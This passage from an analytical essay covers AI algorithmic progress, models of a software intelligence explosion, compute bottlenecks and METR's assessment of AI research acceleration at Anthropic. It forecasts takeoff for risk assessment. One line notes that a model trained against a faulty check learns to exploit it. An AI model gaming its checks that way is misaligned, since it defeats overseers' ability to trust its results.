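Their calculation assumed that all developers had equally good software at any one time. But some companies had better methods than others, and if those companies also used more compute, it is hard to separate the effect of the methods from the effect of the compute. Ho acknowledges a calculation by Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times lower.

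### Estimates from three to sixty times a year

Ho and colleagues returned to the question in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They put model ability and benchmark difficulty on a single scale, so they could compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmark. They then estimated how much of the rise in ability came from extra compute and how much from software. According to Epoch AI's summary, the compute needed to reach a given ability fell about sixfold each year.

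Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), written for MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, gives a higher figure. Scher fitted lines through the most compute-efficient models of 2023 to 2025 at several levels of ability. The median line implied that the compute needed to reach a given level fell by a factor of 16 a year, while a weighted average of the lines gave a factor of about 60. Scher expected a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

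A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objected that the result depended heavily on two models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. Their developers had apparently used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model would look like a large improvement. Dropping two models from the data lowered the average from about 60 to 44 and left the median unchanged.

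| Estimate | Saving in compute per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | About 3 times | Pre-training, 2012–2023 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025 | About 6 times | Leading models, scored on many tests |
| Scher, 2025 | 16 times (median) or 60 (weighted average) | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025, with post-training |
| Ho, 2026 | About 10 times (80% interval 2 to 50) | A personal best guess, with post-training |

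Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. The 2024 estimate used models' loss on text, which doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. Test scores do, but they can exaggerate progress if developers train on material that resembles the tests. Catching up is also easier than leading, because a developer can distil a model that already exists. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the ability of Google's BERT with 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute Google had already used to train BERT.

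High estimates of software progress are hard to reconcile with how little model designs have changed. If software had become ten times more efficient each year, it would have improved about a millionfold in the almost six years between OpenAI's release of GPT-2 and DeepSeek's release of V3. Yet both models are Transformers with fairly modest differences. Ho therefore suspects that much of the gain came from better data, and much of the rest from using a few old ideas at a larger scale.

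### Taking a modern model apart

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) looked for the individual improvements behind the 22,000-fold reduction in compute. In experiments called ablations, the researchers replaced one component at a time of a small modern Transformer with its older equivalent and measured how much more training compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

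Most of the improvements were small. Efficiency improved by a factor of 1.87 with a better way of keeping the network's internal numbers in a stable range, 1.67 with a newer learning rule, and 1.44 with a newer way of marking word order. Changing the schedule for adjusting the step size during training made almost no difference.

Even these figures overstate the total, because the savings don't multiply. Multiplying the savings from four of the changes gives a factor of 3.55, but when the researchers reverted all four at once, they measured only 1.33. They compare this to putting a Model T Ford's engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it.

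Together, the changes they tested, including the switch to the Transformer, saved a factor of 7.9 at this small scale. They then added published estimates for better data, better ways of cutting text into tokens, and "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network processes each token. This raised the total to about 76, which is still 290 times too small.

They found most of the missing factor by training models of different sizes. Before the Transformer, the standard design for language models was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with model size. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as Transformers to reach the weaker of two performance levels, and 29 times as much to reach the stronger. But reverting the later refinements to the Transformer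 increased the compute needed by about the same factor at every size.

The other scale-dependent improvement was the Chinchilla rule, which corrected a mistake in an earlier rule for dividing extra compute between a bigger network and more text. Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, published the earlier rule in 2020. The correction made little difference until training runs became large. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives about 270 million weights and 6 billion tokens, almost the same as the Chinchilla rule. At $10^{23}$ FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives about 220 billion weights and only 75 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla rule gives about 29 billion weights and 580 billion tokens.

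Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023:

$$\underbrace{352}_{\text{Transformer}}\times\underbrace{3.7}_{\text{corrected balance}}\times\underbrace{2.6}_{\text{everything else}}\approx 3{,}400.$$

On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. That total is about 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate of 22,000. Better data and many small, unmeasured improvements could each explain some of the gap, or the earlier estimate may have been too high.

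### How an old idea keeps producing gains

The figures that Ho quotes from an earlier version of the same experiments make the effect of scale easy to see. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 6.3 times at $10^{15}$ FLOP and 26 times at $3\times10^{16}$. If the advantage grows as a power $k$ of compute, then

$$k = \frac{\ln(26/6.3)}{\ln 30} \approx 0.42.$$

At $10^{23}$ FLOP, the advantage would be

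$$6.3\times\left(\frac{10^{23}}{10^{15}}\right)^{0.42}\approx 14{,}000.$$

A developer who only trained larger Transformers after 2017 would therefore seem to have made enormous software progress. The revised experiments give a slightly lower exponent, about 0.39, which lowers the figure at $10^{23}$ to roughly 8,000.

Neither number is reliable. The larger of the two measurements was at $3\times10^{16}$ FLOP, and $10^{23}$ is more than three million times that. If the difference between the two scaling trends were 25% larger or smaller, the total gain of 3,400 at 2023 compute could be anything from 485 to 35,860. An earlier version of the paper put that total at 6,930. LSTMs might also have done better at large scale if researchers had spent years tuning them, as they have with Transformers. The gap did widen over the range Gundlach and colleagues tested.

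The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers becomes about 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, because leading developers' compute has grown about fourfold a year. The same series shows no improvement relative to ordinary Transformers of the same size, since it is always twice as efficient as they are. A forecast that extends the 63% trend therefore depends partly on the supply of chips.

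How much this distorts the estimates depends on how often developers measure. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example. A company trains a model with $10^{25}$ FLOP in 2025 and another with $3\times10^{25}$ FLOP in 2026. The old methods would have needed $10^{26}$ FLOP to match the new model, so the company reports a 3.3-fold gain. If it had tested the new methods at the 2025 budget, it might have found a 2.5-fold gain. Davidson guesses that companies compare their methods every few months, which keeps the distortion small. Comparing a 2023 model with a 2012 LSTM produces a far larger distortion.

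### What the Transformer suggests about the next breakthrough

This history supports Yudkowsky's view that a few ideas can matter far more than all the others. It fits less well with Hanson's account of innovation, in which most progress comes from small improvements. But the Transformer didn't bring a sudden takeoff. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that its advantage was already perhaps 77-fold at the compute in use in 2017. That advantage grew over the following years as developers bought more chips. Progress would also look like this if learning depended on a slowly growing supply of compute.

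The next such idea might take effect much faster because compute is now more plentiful. In 2017 nobody was training language models with $10^{23}$ FLOP, so nobody could get the Transformer's full benefit at once. Developers now have clusters that can exceed that amount in an hour. If someone found a design whose advantage over the Transformer grew with scale in the same way, a company could go straight to a large training run and get years' worth of measured progress within months.

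It might take a big company to notice a scale-dependent improvement, though. Gundlach and colleagues point out that one can look modest in a small experiment, and they allow that some might even make small models worse. They estimate that at $10^{16}$ FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over a decade in which hardware improved 32-fold. This is awkward for Byrnes, who expects a small group to find the new learning algorithm with a few chips. His prediction requires an algorithm that already works impressively at small scale, unlike the improvements that mattered most for language models.

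### The case for data

In 2025, Beren Millidge argued that better training data accounts for much of the AI progress that forecasters usually call "algorithmic", meaning whatever they don't credit to compute. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same design and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but is far more capable. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's training data included huge numbers of synthetic mathematics and programming problems, as well as questions like those used to test models.

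Millidge compares the two models to equally clever children taking an exam, one of whom does much better after preparing for it since birth. Llama 2 could probably answer more questions about obscure internet forums from 2008, but no one tests for that. Millidge offers this as a judgement from experience, without detailed evidence, and proposes checking it by training an old and a new design on both old and new data, with the same compute each time.

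Patel and Han ran almost exactly this experiment in 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one openly published recipe for building a model and one public dataset. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a fully open model. The oldest dataset contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and the newest contained text that a classifier had picked out as likely to improve a model. They trained small models with combinations of recipe and dataset, using between $10^{17}$ and $10^{19}$ FLOP. Because loss on different datasets isn't comparable, they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

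| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Equivalent increase in compute | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Newer recipe, same data | 3.7 times | 1.24 times |
| Newer data, same recipe | 12 times | 1.51 times |
| Both | About 15 times | 1.57 times |

The multiplier from data was 3.2 times as large as the multiplier from design. Changing both together gave a gain well below 44, the product of the two multipliers, much as Gundlach and colleagues found with their components.

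Patel and Han's experiment doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues' result. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the largest single improvement in design had happened before Patel and Han's first year. They also scored models on tests, whereas Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on ordinary web text, where carefully selected training data helps less. Researchers will tend to find that design matters more than data if they measure loss, and the reverse if they use school-style questions.

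Patel and Han themselves doubt that the ratio holds for large models. A small model can store little, so its developers have to choose the text carefully, but a large one can benefit even from a lot of mediocre text, and strict filtering might leave too little to train it on. Many design changes also make large training runs possible by preventing them from becoming unstable or running out of memory, and experiments on small models don't measure that benefit. Whether one dataset counts as better than another also depends partly on the test. One dataset with many scientific papers, patents and legal opinions did worse than the older Reddit-based one, probably because the tests didn't cover such material.

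If data is the main source of progress, most of the improvement has been in what models learn, and it has come from steady engineering at about 50% a year. That favours a slow takeoff, especially because the datasets in the experiment were mostly selected from the same web crawl, and developers can select from it only a limited number of times. Millidge thought the need for so much expert-written material suggested that models still lacked some central ability to learn, and shifted somewhat towards expecting AGI later. Greenblatt makes the best argument against a slow takeoff, which is that choosing data involves the kind of trial and error that automated researchers could do quickly.

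### Byrnes's five kinds of progress

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes divides algorithmic improvements to language models into five kinds to find out whether the models needed thousands of person-years of algorithmic research.

| Kind of progress | Byrnes's rough estimate |
|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | The Transformer, the corrected balance of weights and text, then perhaps 10 times since 2018 |
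| Longer context windows | Probably very important, but he has no figure |
| Tuning for particular hardware | Perhaps 20 times compared with a careless first version, with a firm ceiling |
| Better data, including distillation | Important, but he has no overall figure |
| New methods such as reinforcement learning, reasoning and tool use | Hard to express as a saving in compute |

Byrnes doubts the high estimates of how fast algorithms improve, because a tenfold gain in the core algorithm since 2018 is only about 30% a year. Gains from hardware tuning are also limited, since a chip can't do more than 100% of the work it was designed for. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that algorithms and better use of hardware improved efficiency about fourfold each year. Byrnes thought this implied at least a 3,000-fold gain over seven years and couldn't find its source. A commenter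 pointed out that Amodei had given only the current rate.

Byrnes suspects that some of the savings are counted twice. Suppose a company uses its chips at 60% of their top speed, then buys more chips, and the extra communication between them lowers this to 40%. Its engineers then get it back to 60%. Their improvements are real and worth a factor of 1.5, but the company's compute has grown only in proportion to its number of chips, so counting both the larger cluster and the factor of 1.5 overstates the gain.

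He checked his account against nanochat, Karpathy's small training program. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and nanochat can now match it on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests this split:

$$\underbrace{6}_{\text{cheaper hardware}}\times\underbrace{5}_{\text{core algorithm}}\times\underbrace{2.5}_{\text{tuning}}\times\underbrace{8}_{\text{data}} = 600.$$

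Software alone cut the cost of training by a factor of 100 in seven years, or just under 2 each year. Only the total reduction, which includes hardware, comes from actual costs. Byrnes chose the four factors to see whether his explanation could fit that total, and other splits would also fit.

Byrnes is interested in these numbers because they bear on takeoff speed. If researchers normally get close to the best possible efficiency soon after they find a new approach, a new type of AI could go from its first working version to an excellent one very quickly. If they normally need many years of small improvements, Greenblatt is right to expect a series of weaker versions first. Byrnes thinks the history of language models supports the first possibility, because the core algorithm has improved so little since the Transformer.

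The evidence for this is modest, as Byrnes admits. Even a tenfold improvement would make a big difference to a team with a fixed number of chips. Image recognition also improved faster, with earlier research cited by Gundlach and colleagues finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. And some of the best-funded laboratories got the balance between the number of weights and the amount of training text wrong for about two years, partly because finding the mistake took many expensive training runs. Byrnes's new type of AI would avoid that problem only if it needs as little compute as he believes.

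### What the breakdown leaves out

Commenters disputed several of Byrnes's estimates. One listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, including a learning rule called Muon that the commenter credited with a twofold gain in efficiency. One of the paper's researchers replied that they had covered techniques only up to 2023 because the estimate they were trying to explain ended there. Byrnes first estimated the gain in the core algorithm at three to five times, then raised it to ten after this discussion.

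The same commenter thought Byrnes had greatly overestimated the value of hardware tuning. Published training runs from 2019 to 2025 ran at 30% to 55% of their chips' top speed, with no steady upward trend. Byrnes answered that tuning can be valuable without raising this percentage, because larger clusters and faster chips keep making the same percentage harder to maintain.

Another exchange shows how hard it is to separate the effects of design and data when companies keep both secret. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on a test of common sense while using about a tenth of the compute. A commenter took this as evidence of progress in algorithms, despite seeing no obvious algorithm in the published descriptions that would explain it. Byrnes pointed out that DeepMind's training text contained about 20 times as many gigabytes of books as the other models' did.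 Either algorithms or data could explain the result.

One commenter objected to the categories themselves. Byrnes counted synthetic data as data, but it takes an algorithm to produce it. AlphaGo Zero generated all its own games, and most people would credit its success to algorithms. Similarly, reinforcement learning made sets of checkable problems valuable, whereas earlier language models could have made little use of them. The commenter concluded that it makes little sense to ask how much of this progress came from the method and how much from the problems, since neither would have worked alone.

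For takeoff speed, it's more useful to ask what limits the supply of training data. People can write only as many problems by hand as expert time allows, but a program that generates and checks problems can produce more as compute grows and the program improves. That program is part of the architecture, so a short new piece of code could, in principle, produce a large new stock of training data within days. This scenario combines Yudkowsky's powerful insight with Byrnes's fast learner, and a breakdown that assigns the whole gain to "data" would leave out the code's contribution.

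### Anthropic's account of recent progress

The companies that train recent models have the best evidence about them. In December 2026, Kaplan, whose 2020 rule the Chinchilla team corrected, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, said the same day that much of the recent gain came from better algorithms and that compute was a poorer guide to progress than outsiders assumed, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

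Anthropic's compute figures make this plausible. The $10^{26}$ FLOP that most of its 2026 models stayed under is only about five times what GPT-4 used. If the Transformer's advantage grows as compute to the power 0.42, five times the compute raises it by

$$5^{0.42}\approx 2.$$

Larger training runs have therefore only about doubled the benefit of switching from LSTMs, which is far too little to explain how much better the 2026 models are. Ho had reached a similar conclusion before Anthropic published its figures. Models had recently improved without much growth in training compute, and Ho thought better data explained this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms. But reinforcement learning, which Gundlach and colleagues' experiments don't cover, may have scale-dependent gains of its own.

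Kaplan's statement doesn't settle whether progress came from algorithms or data. If Kaplan uses "algorithmic" in the broad sense that Millidge complained about, Millidge could agree with him. The statement also doesn't specify whether Anthropic's progress came from a few large discoveries or hundreds of small ones, so both Yudkowsky and Hanson could cite it. And Anthropic may be unusual, since McCandlish said the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors.

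Rapid improvement at a nearly constant scale weakens the argument that progress has to wait for bigger training runs, because a company that improves its models this way can keep doing so even if new chip factories and power plants arrive late. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the work on algorithms, even without much larger training runs. Kaplan nevertheless called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Chips that a company doesn't need for its final training run can still be essential for the experiments it uses to choose an algorithm.

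## Whether AI research can speed up without more compute

If AI takes over AI research, a company can add researchers by copying software, but a software intelligence explosion would have to run on the chips the company already has. Whether such an explosion is possible depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find and how much research can speed up without more chips.

### The feedback loop

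Let $A$ be the efficiency of a company's software, meaning how much ability it gets from a given amount of compute, and let $E$ be all the research effort that has gone into the software so far. The key number in the theory is $r$, the number of times $A$ doubles when $E$ doubles once. In suitable units,

$$A = E^{r}.$$

A low $r$ means improvements quickly become harder to find. A fixed team of human researchers adds the same amount to $E$ every month, so each doubling of $A$ takes longer than the last, whatever $r$ is.

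AI researchers are different because they run on the software they are improving. When it becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research:

$$\frac{dE}{dt} \propto A.$$

Each new doubling of $A$ needs $2^{1/r}$ times as much additional effort as the one before, but the company now gets through that effort twice as fast. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of

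$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r-1}.$$

When $r = 1$, the factor is one, so growth is exponential. Each doubling is faster than the last if $r > 1$ and slower if $r < 1$.

| $r$ | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6 months |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 months |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 14 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.5 years |

With $r = 1.2$, the formula gives infinitely efficient software after about nine months. That can't happen, so the formula must fail at some point, and nobody knows how far software could improve before that happens.

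The threshold at $r = 1$ matters less for takeoff speed than it might seem. If the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings, or a thousandfold gain, take little more than a year with $r = 0.9$, even though each doubling takes longer than the last. Takeoff speed also depends on the length of the first doubling. If it took a year, the same gain would take more than six years even with $r = 1.2$.

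All of this assumes that AI does all the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) drops that assumption and distinguishes two benefits of better software. A company can run more AI researchers on each chip, and the AI can take over tasks that only people could do before. Running more copies can speed up research only so much, because research tasks depend on one another. If people still do a tenth of the work, research can go at most ten times as fast, even if AI finishes the rest instantly. To go faster, the company needs AI that can do some of that remaining tenth.

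### How large is r?

In principle, $r$ is easy to estimate. It is the number of doublings in software efficiency over some period, divided by the number of doublings in cumulative research effort. Suppose effort doubles every year. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, $r$ is $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$. If the compute falls sixtyfold, as in the highest of Scher's estimates, $r$ is 5.9. If effort instead quadruples every year, both figures halve.

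Researchers have had more success estimating $r$ in older fields with better records. Both of Forethought's papers on the subject rely heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024, which put $r$ at about 1.4 for image recognition and about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. These estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, and neither field is much like the development of a large language model.

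In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate that $r$ is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central value of about 1.2. They adjusted the historical figures upwards because better software makes AI researchers cleverer as well as more numerous, and downwards partly because past researchers had a growing supply of chips to experiment with. If $r$ is equally likely to be anywhere in this range on a logarithmic scale, the chance that it exceeds 1 is about 58%, but this figure depends on adjustments that are largely guesswork.

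### Why chips might hold research back

Researchers test most ideas by training a model, so a company whose AI produced a hundred times as many ideas could still test only as many as its chips allowed. AI systems that do research also need chips to run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore counts compute for running these systems, compute for experiments and compute for training the next model as separate bottlenecks, alongside human labour and data.

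Scale-dependent improvements cause a different problem. They help mainly in larger training runs, and runs can't keep growing on fixed hardware. An $r$ measured while compute was growing would therefore be far too high. In Gundlach and colleagues' breakdown, scale-dependent changes made up 88% of the software progress they could account for. Removing that share from the figure of 1.6 above would lower $r$ to about 0.19, and each doubling would take about 19 times as long as the last.

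That is an extreme case, since it compares modern models with the LSTMs of 2012, and companies probably test their methods against much more recent models. A company with 100,000 chips could also train on a larger scale than Anthropic usually did in 2026, so scale-dependent improvements could keep helping for a while. The shortage of chips for experiments is the more serious objection, because it would apply from the first day.

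### Replacing chips with researchers

How much a shortage of compute slows AI research depends on whether extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one input can replace another. It is close to zero for a taxi firm, which can't replace drivers with more cars, and high for a bakery that can knead dough by hand or by machine.

The standard formula for the output $R$ of research labour $L$ and experimental compute $K$, weighting the two equally, is

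$$R = \left(\tfrac12 L^{\rho} + \tfrac12 K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose a company keeps $K$ fixed and multiplies its labour.

| $\sigma$ | Research speed with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

If $\sigma$ is below 1, adding AI labour can raise research speed only up to a ceiling. If $\sigma$ is above 1, there is no ceiling, although each extra researcher still adds less than the one before.

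In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first attempt to estimate $\sigma$ for leading AI companies. They looked at how the mix of researchers and compute changed with their relative price, and got opposite results from two versions of the model. Researchers and compute were strong substitutes in the basic version, while $\sigma$ was about zero in the other.

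An invented example shows how the same records can do this. Over some years, the price of a FLOP falls tenfold while researchers' pay stays the same, and companies come to use 100 times as much research compute for each researcher. They have responded strongly to the lower price, and

$$\sigma = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln 10} = 2.$$

But suppose that only experiments close in size to the best current models are informative, and that those models have grown 100-fold. Such an experiment now costs ten times as much as it used to, yet each researcher still runs the same number. Companies haven't responded to the price at all, so $\sigma = 0$.

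The disagreement is therefore about what counts as a useful experiment, and more data on wages and chip prices wouldn't resolve it on its own. Each version is probably wrong if taken to its extreme. Researchers learn a lot from small models, or they wouldn't train so many. But the mistake that the Chinchilla rule corrected hardly showed up in small models. Whitfill and Wu also warn that their figures for research compute and wages are limited, because companies publish little about either.

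Greenblatt uses a formula between these two extremes, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, also adopts:

$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55}K^{0.45}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is exactly 1. Doubling the labour with the same experimental compute speeds up research by a factor of $2^{0.55} \approx 1.46$ instead of 2. The loop then accelerates only if $r$ is above $1/0.55 \approx 1.8$, well above Davidson and Houlden's middle estimate.

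### Eth and Davidson's replies

Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argues that fixed compute would slow the loop down but would not necessarily stop it. Their main reason is that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a company can train a model of a given ability with half the compute, it can run twice as many experiments on such models with the same chips. The number of experiments it can run then grows along with the number of AI researchers.

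This makes a large difference. Suppose $r = 1.4$ when labour and experiments grow together.

| What grows as the software improves | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|
| Labour and experiments | 0.82 |
| Labour only, with Greenblatt's formula | 1.12 |
| Labour only, with $\sigma$ near 0 | 1.64 |

The last row is no better than a fixed team of human researchers would manage.

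Eth and Davidson's reply works if an experiment has to reach a certain level of ability to be informative, because better software reduces the compute needed to reach that level. But some experiments have to use a certain number of FLOP, and the reply doesn't work for those. A researcher who wants to know whether a learning rule stays stable over $10^{26}$ operations has to perform about $10^{26}$ operations, however good the rest of the software is. Nobody has published a count of how often companies need each kind of experiment.

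Training time is the other obstacle that Eth and Davidson consider. If every new generation takes months to train, the loop can't repeat more than once every few months. Again they answer that better algorithms shorten the run. After an eightfold gain in efficiency, a model that took three months to train would take 11 days. But the company also wants a better model, and it can't use the same gain both to shorten training and to improve the model. If it used half the doublings in efficiency for each, progress could still accelerate, but more slowly than in the simple formula.

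There is also reason to doubt very low values of $\sigma$. At 0.5, with equal weights, an unlimited number of brilliant researchers working at unlimited speed could only double the pace of research. They could presumably do better than that by choosing experiments more carefully, finding mistakes before a run started and getting more out of old results. But some experiments would still be necessary however good the researchers' judgement was, so this argument supports a higher ceiling more than it supports no ceiling.

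### A loop through training data

AI systems could keep improving their successors through better training data, without a better architecture. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* describes the process as AI improving "AI algorithms and data". A model could write training tasks and environments, developers could train the next model on them, and that model could write better ones.

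Writing the tasks would take few chips. If a model with 100 billion active weights used a million tokens to write and test each task, that would take $2\times10^{17}$ FLOP per task. A cluster of 100,000 chips that generated text at a tenth of its training speed could produce about 1.7 million tasks a day. Even 1% of the cluster could produce 17,000 a day, far more than a company could get from human experts.

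Quality is much harder to supply than quantity. A task on which the model almost always succeeds, or almost always fails, has little to teach it. If the model passes with probability $s$, the result carries

$$-s\log_2 s - (1-s)\log_2(1-s)$$

bits of information, which is one bit at $s = 0.5$ but only 0.08 at $s = 0.01$ or $s = 0.99$. As the model improves, its old tasks become too easy and it needs harder ones. AlphaGo Zero got these automatically, because it played against itself and its opponent was always about as good as it was. A model that writes its own programming problems could do something similar if it could judge what lay just beyond its ability.

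Go also has rules that determine who won, but in most fields the model would have to write both the task and the check on its answers. A model trained against a faulty check learns to exploit the fault, and if it then wrote the next set of checks, the faults could build up. The loop should therefore work best in programming and mathematics, where answers are easier to check. That might be enough to speed up AI research, even if the loop did little for law or management.

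Nobody has a good estimate of $r$ for data. Patel and Han found a twelvefold gain from better public datasets over six years, which is 3.6 doublings. If the effort to improve datasets doubled every year over that period, $r$ was 0.6, and if it doubled every two years, $r$ was 1.2. These gains came from selecting web pages, so they may be a poor guide to the gains from writing new tasks. A feedback loop that runs on better data would also still be limited by the shortage of chips, since the only sure way to find out whether new tasks help is to train a model on them.

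### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Most of this was theoretical until November 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published the most detailed outside study so far of whether AI is speeding up a leading company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

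METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the assessment for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during the period and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

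The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the score has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Models that Anthropic hadn't released were important to this finding because, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the data from public models alone could still be explained as a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

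The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most of these analyses fit the data about equally well. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which makes the later increase look larger. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

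METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. If METR is right, the rate of progress from other sources must have more than doubled. For example, if half of the earlier progress came from growth in training compute, and that half continued at its old pace, progress from everything else would have had to triple to double the total.

METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration is much less secure. METR thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that when Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, an earlier model whose abilities had jumped, the company interviewed the people responsible and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. If Anthropic was right, AI can hardly have caused the first part of the acceleration.

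Staff think AI makes them much more than twice as productive. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a March 2026 poll of 130 research employees, in which the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. By October, the average estimate in informal staff polls was a speed-up of about twelvefold. With the same experimental compute, Greenblatt's formula implies that a fourfold increase in labour makes progress 2.1 times as fast, and a twelvefold increase makes it 3.9 times as fast. The fourfold estimate fits METR's result quite well. The twelvefold estimate would suggest either that chips are a tighter limit than the formula assumes or that people are bad at estimating their own speed. METR treated the informal polls as very loose evidence.

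### Extra chips for research

AI research that speeds up without more training compute may still use more compute for experiments. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Running those extra experiments takes compute.

Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have had a strong reason to increase its research compute in step with the productivity of its researchers. If both rise by a factor of $k$, Greenblatt's formula gives

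$$k^{0.55}\times k^{0.45} = k,$$

and on a logarithmic scale AI labour accounts for 55% of the gain. Applied to the 80% that METR attributes to AI, this leaves AI with 44% of the acceleration and gives 36% to the extra chips.

Tadepalli infers the extra chips from Anthropic's incentives and has no figures for them. Anthropic would have added fewer if chips became scarcer and more expensive as it used more of them. AI could fairly be credited with the acceleration from the extra chips if it made the additional experiments worthwhile, but a software intelligence explosion has to happen without those chips. If AI and research compute both doubled, AI on its own would have sped up progress by a factor of 1.46.

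Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This is good evidence about what Anthropic will be able to do in 2027. It's weaker evidence about whether research could speed up on fixed hardware, because Anthropic expects to keep getting more chips. Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether it depends on a growing supply of chips.

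### Anthropic's threshold and Google's results

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates progress. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company described the speed-up from AI as significant but still less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the report's private version put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

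Five days after METR published this, Anthropic stated in an amended S-1 securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy applies to expected acceleration as well as observed acceleration. The statement is therefore mainly a forecast, and adds little to METR's evidence about what had already happened.

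Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), by contrast, found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research as a whole, although AI had automated some parts of the work. According to Decrypt's article on the report that month, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

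In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term there means AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much less than a runaway loop.

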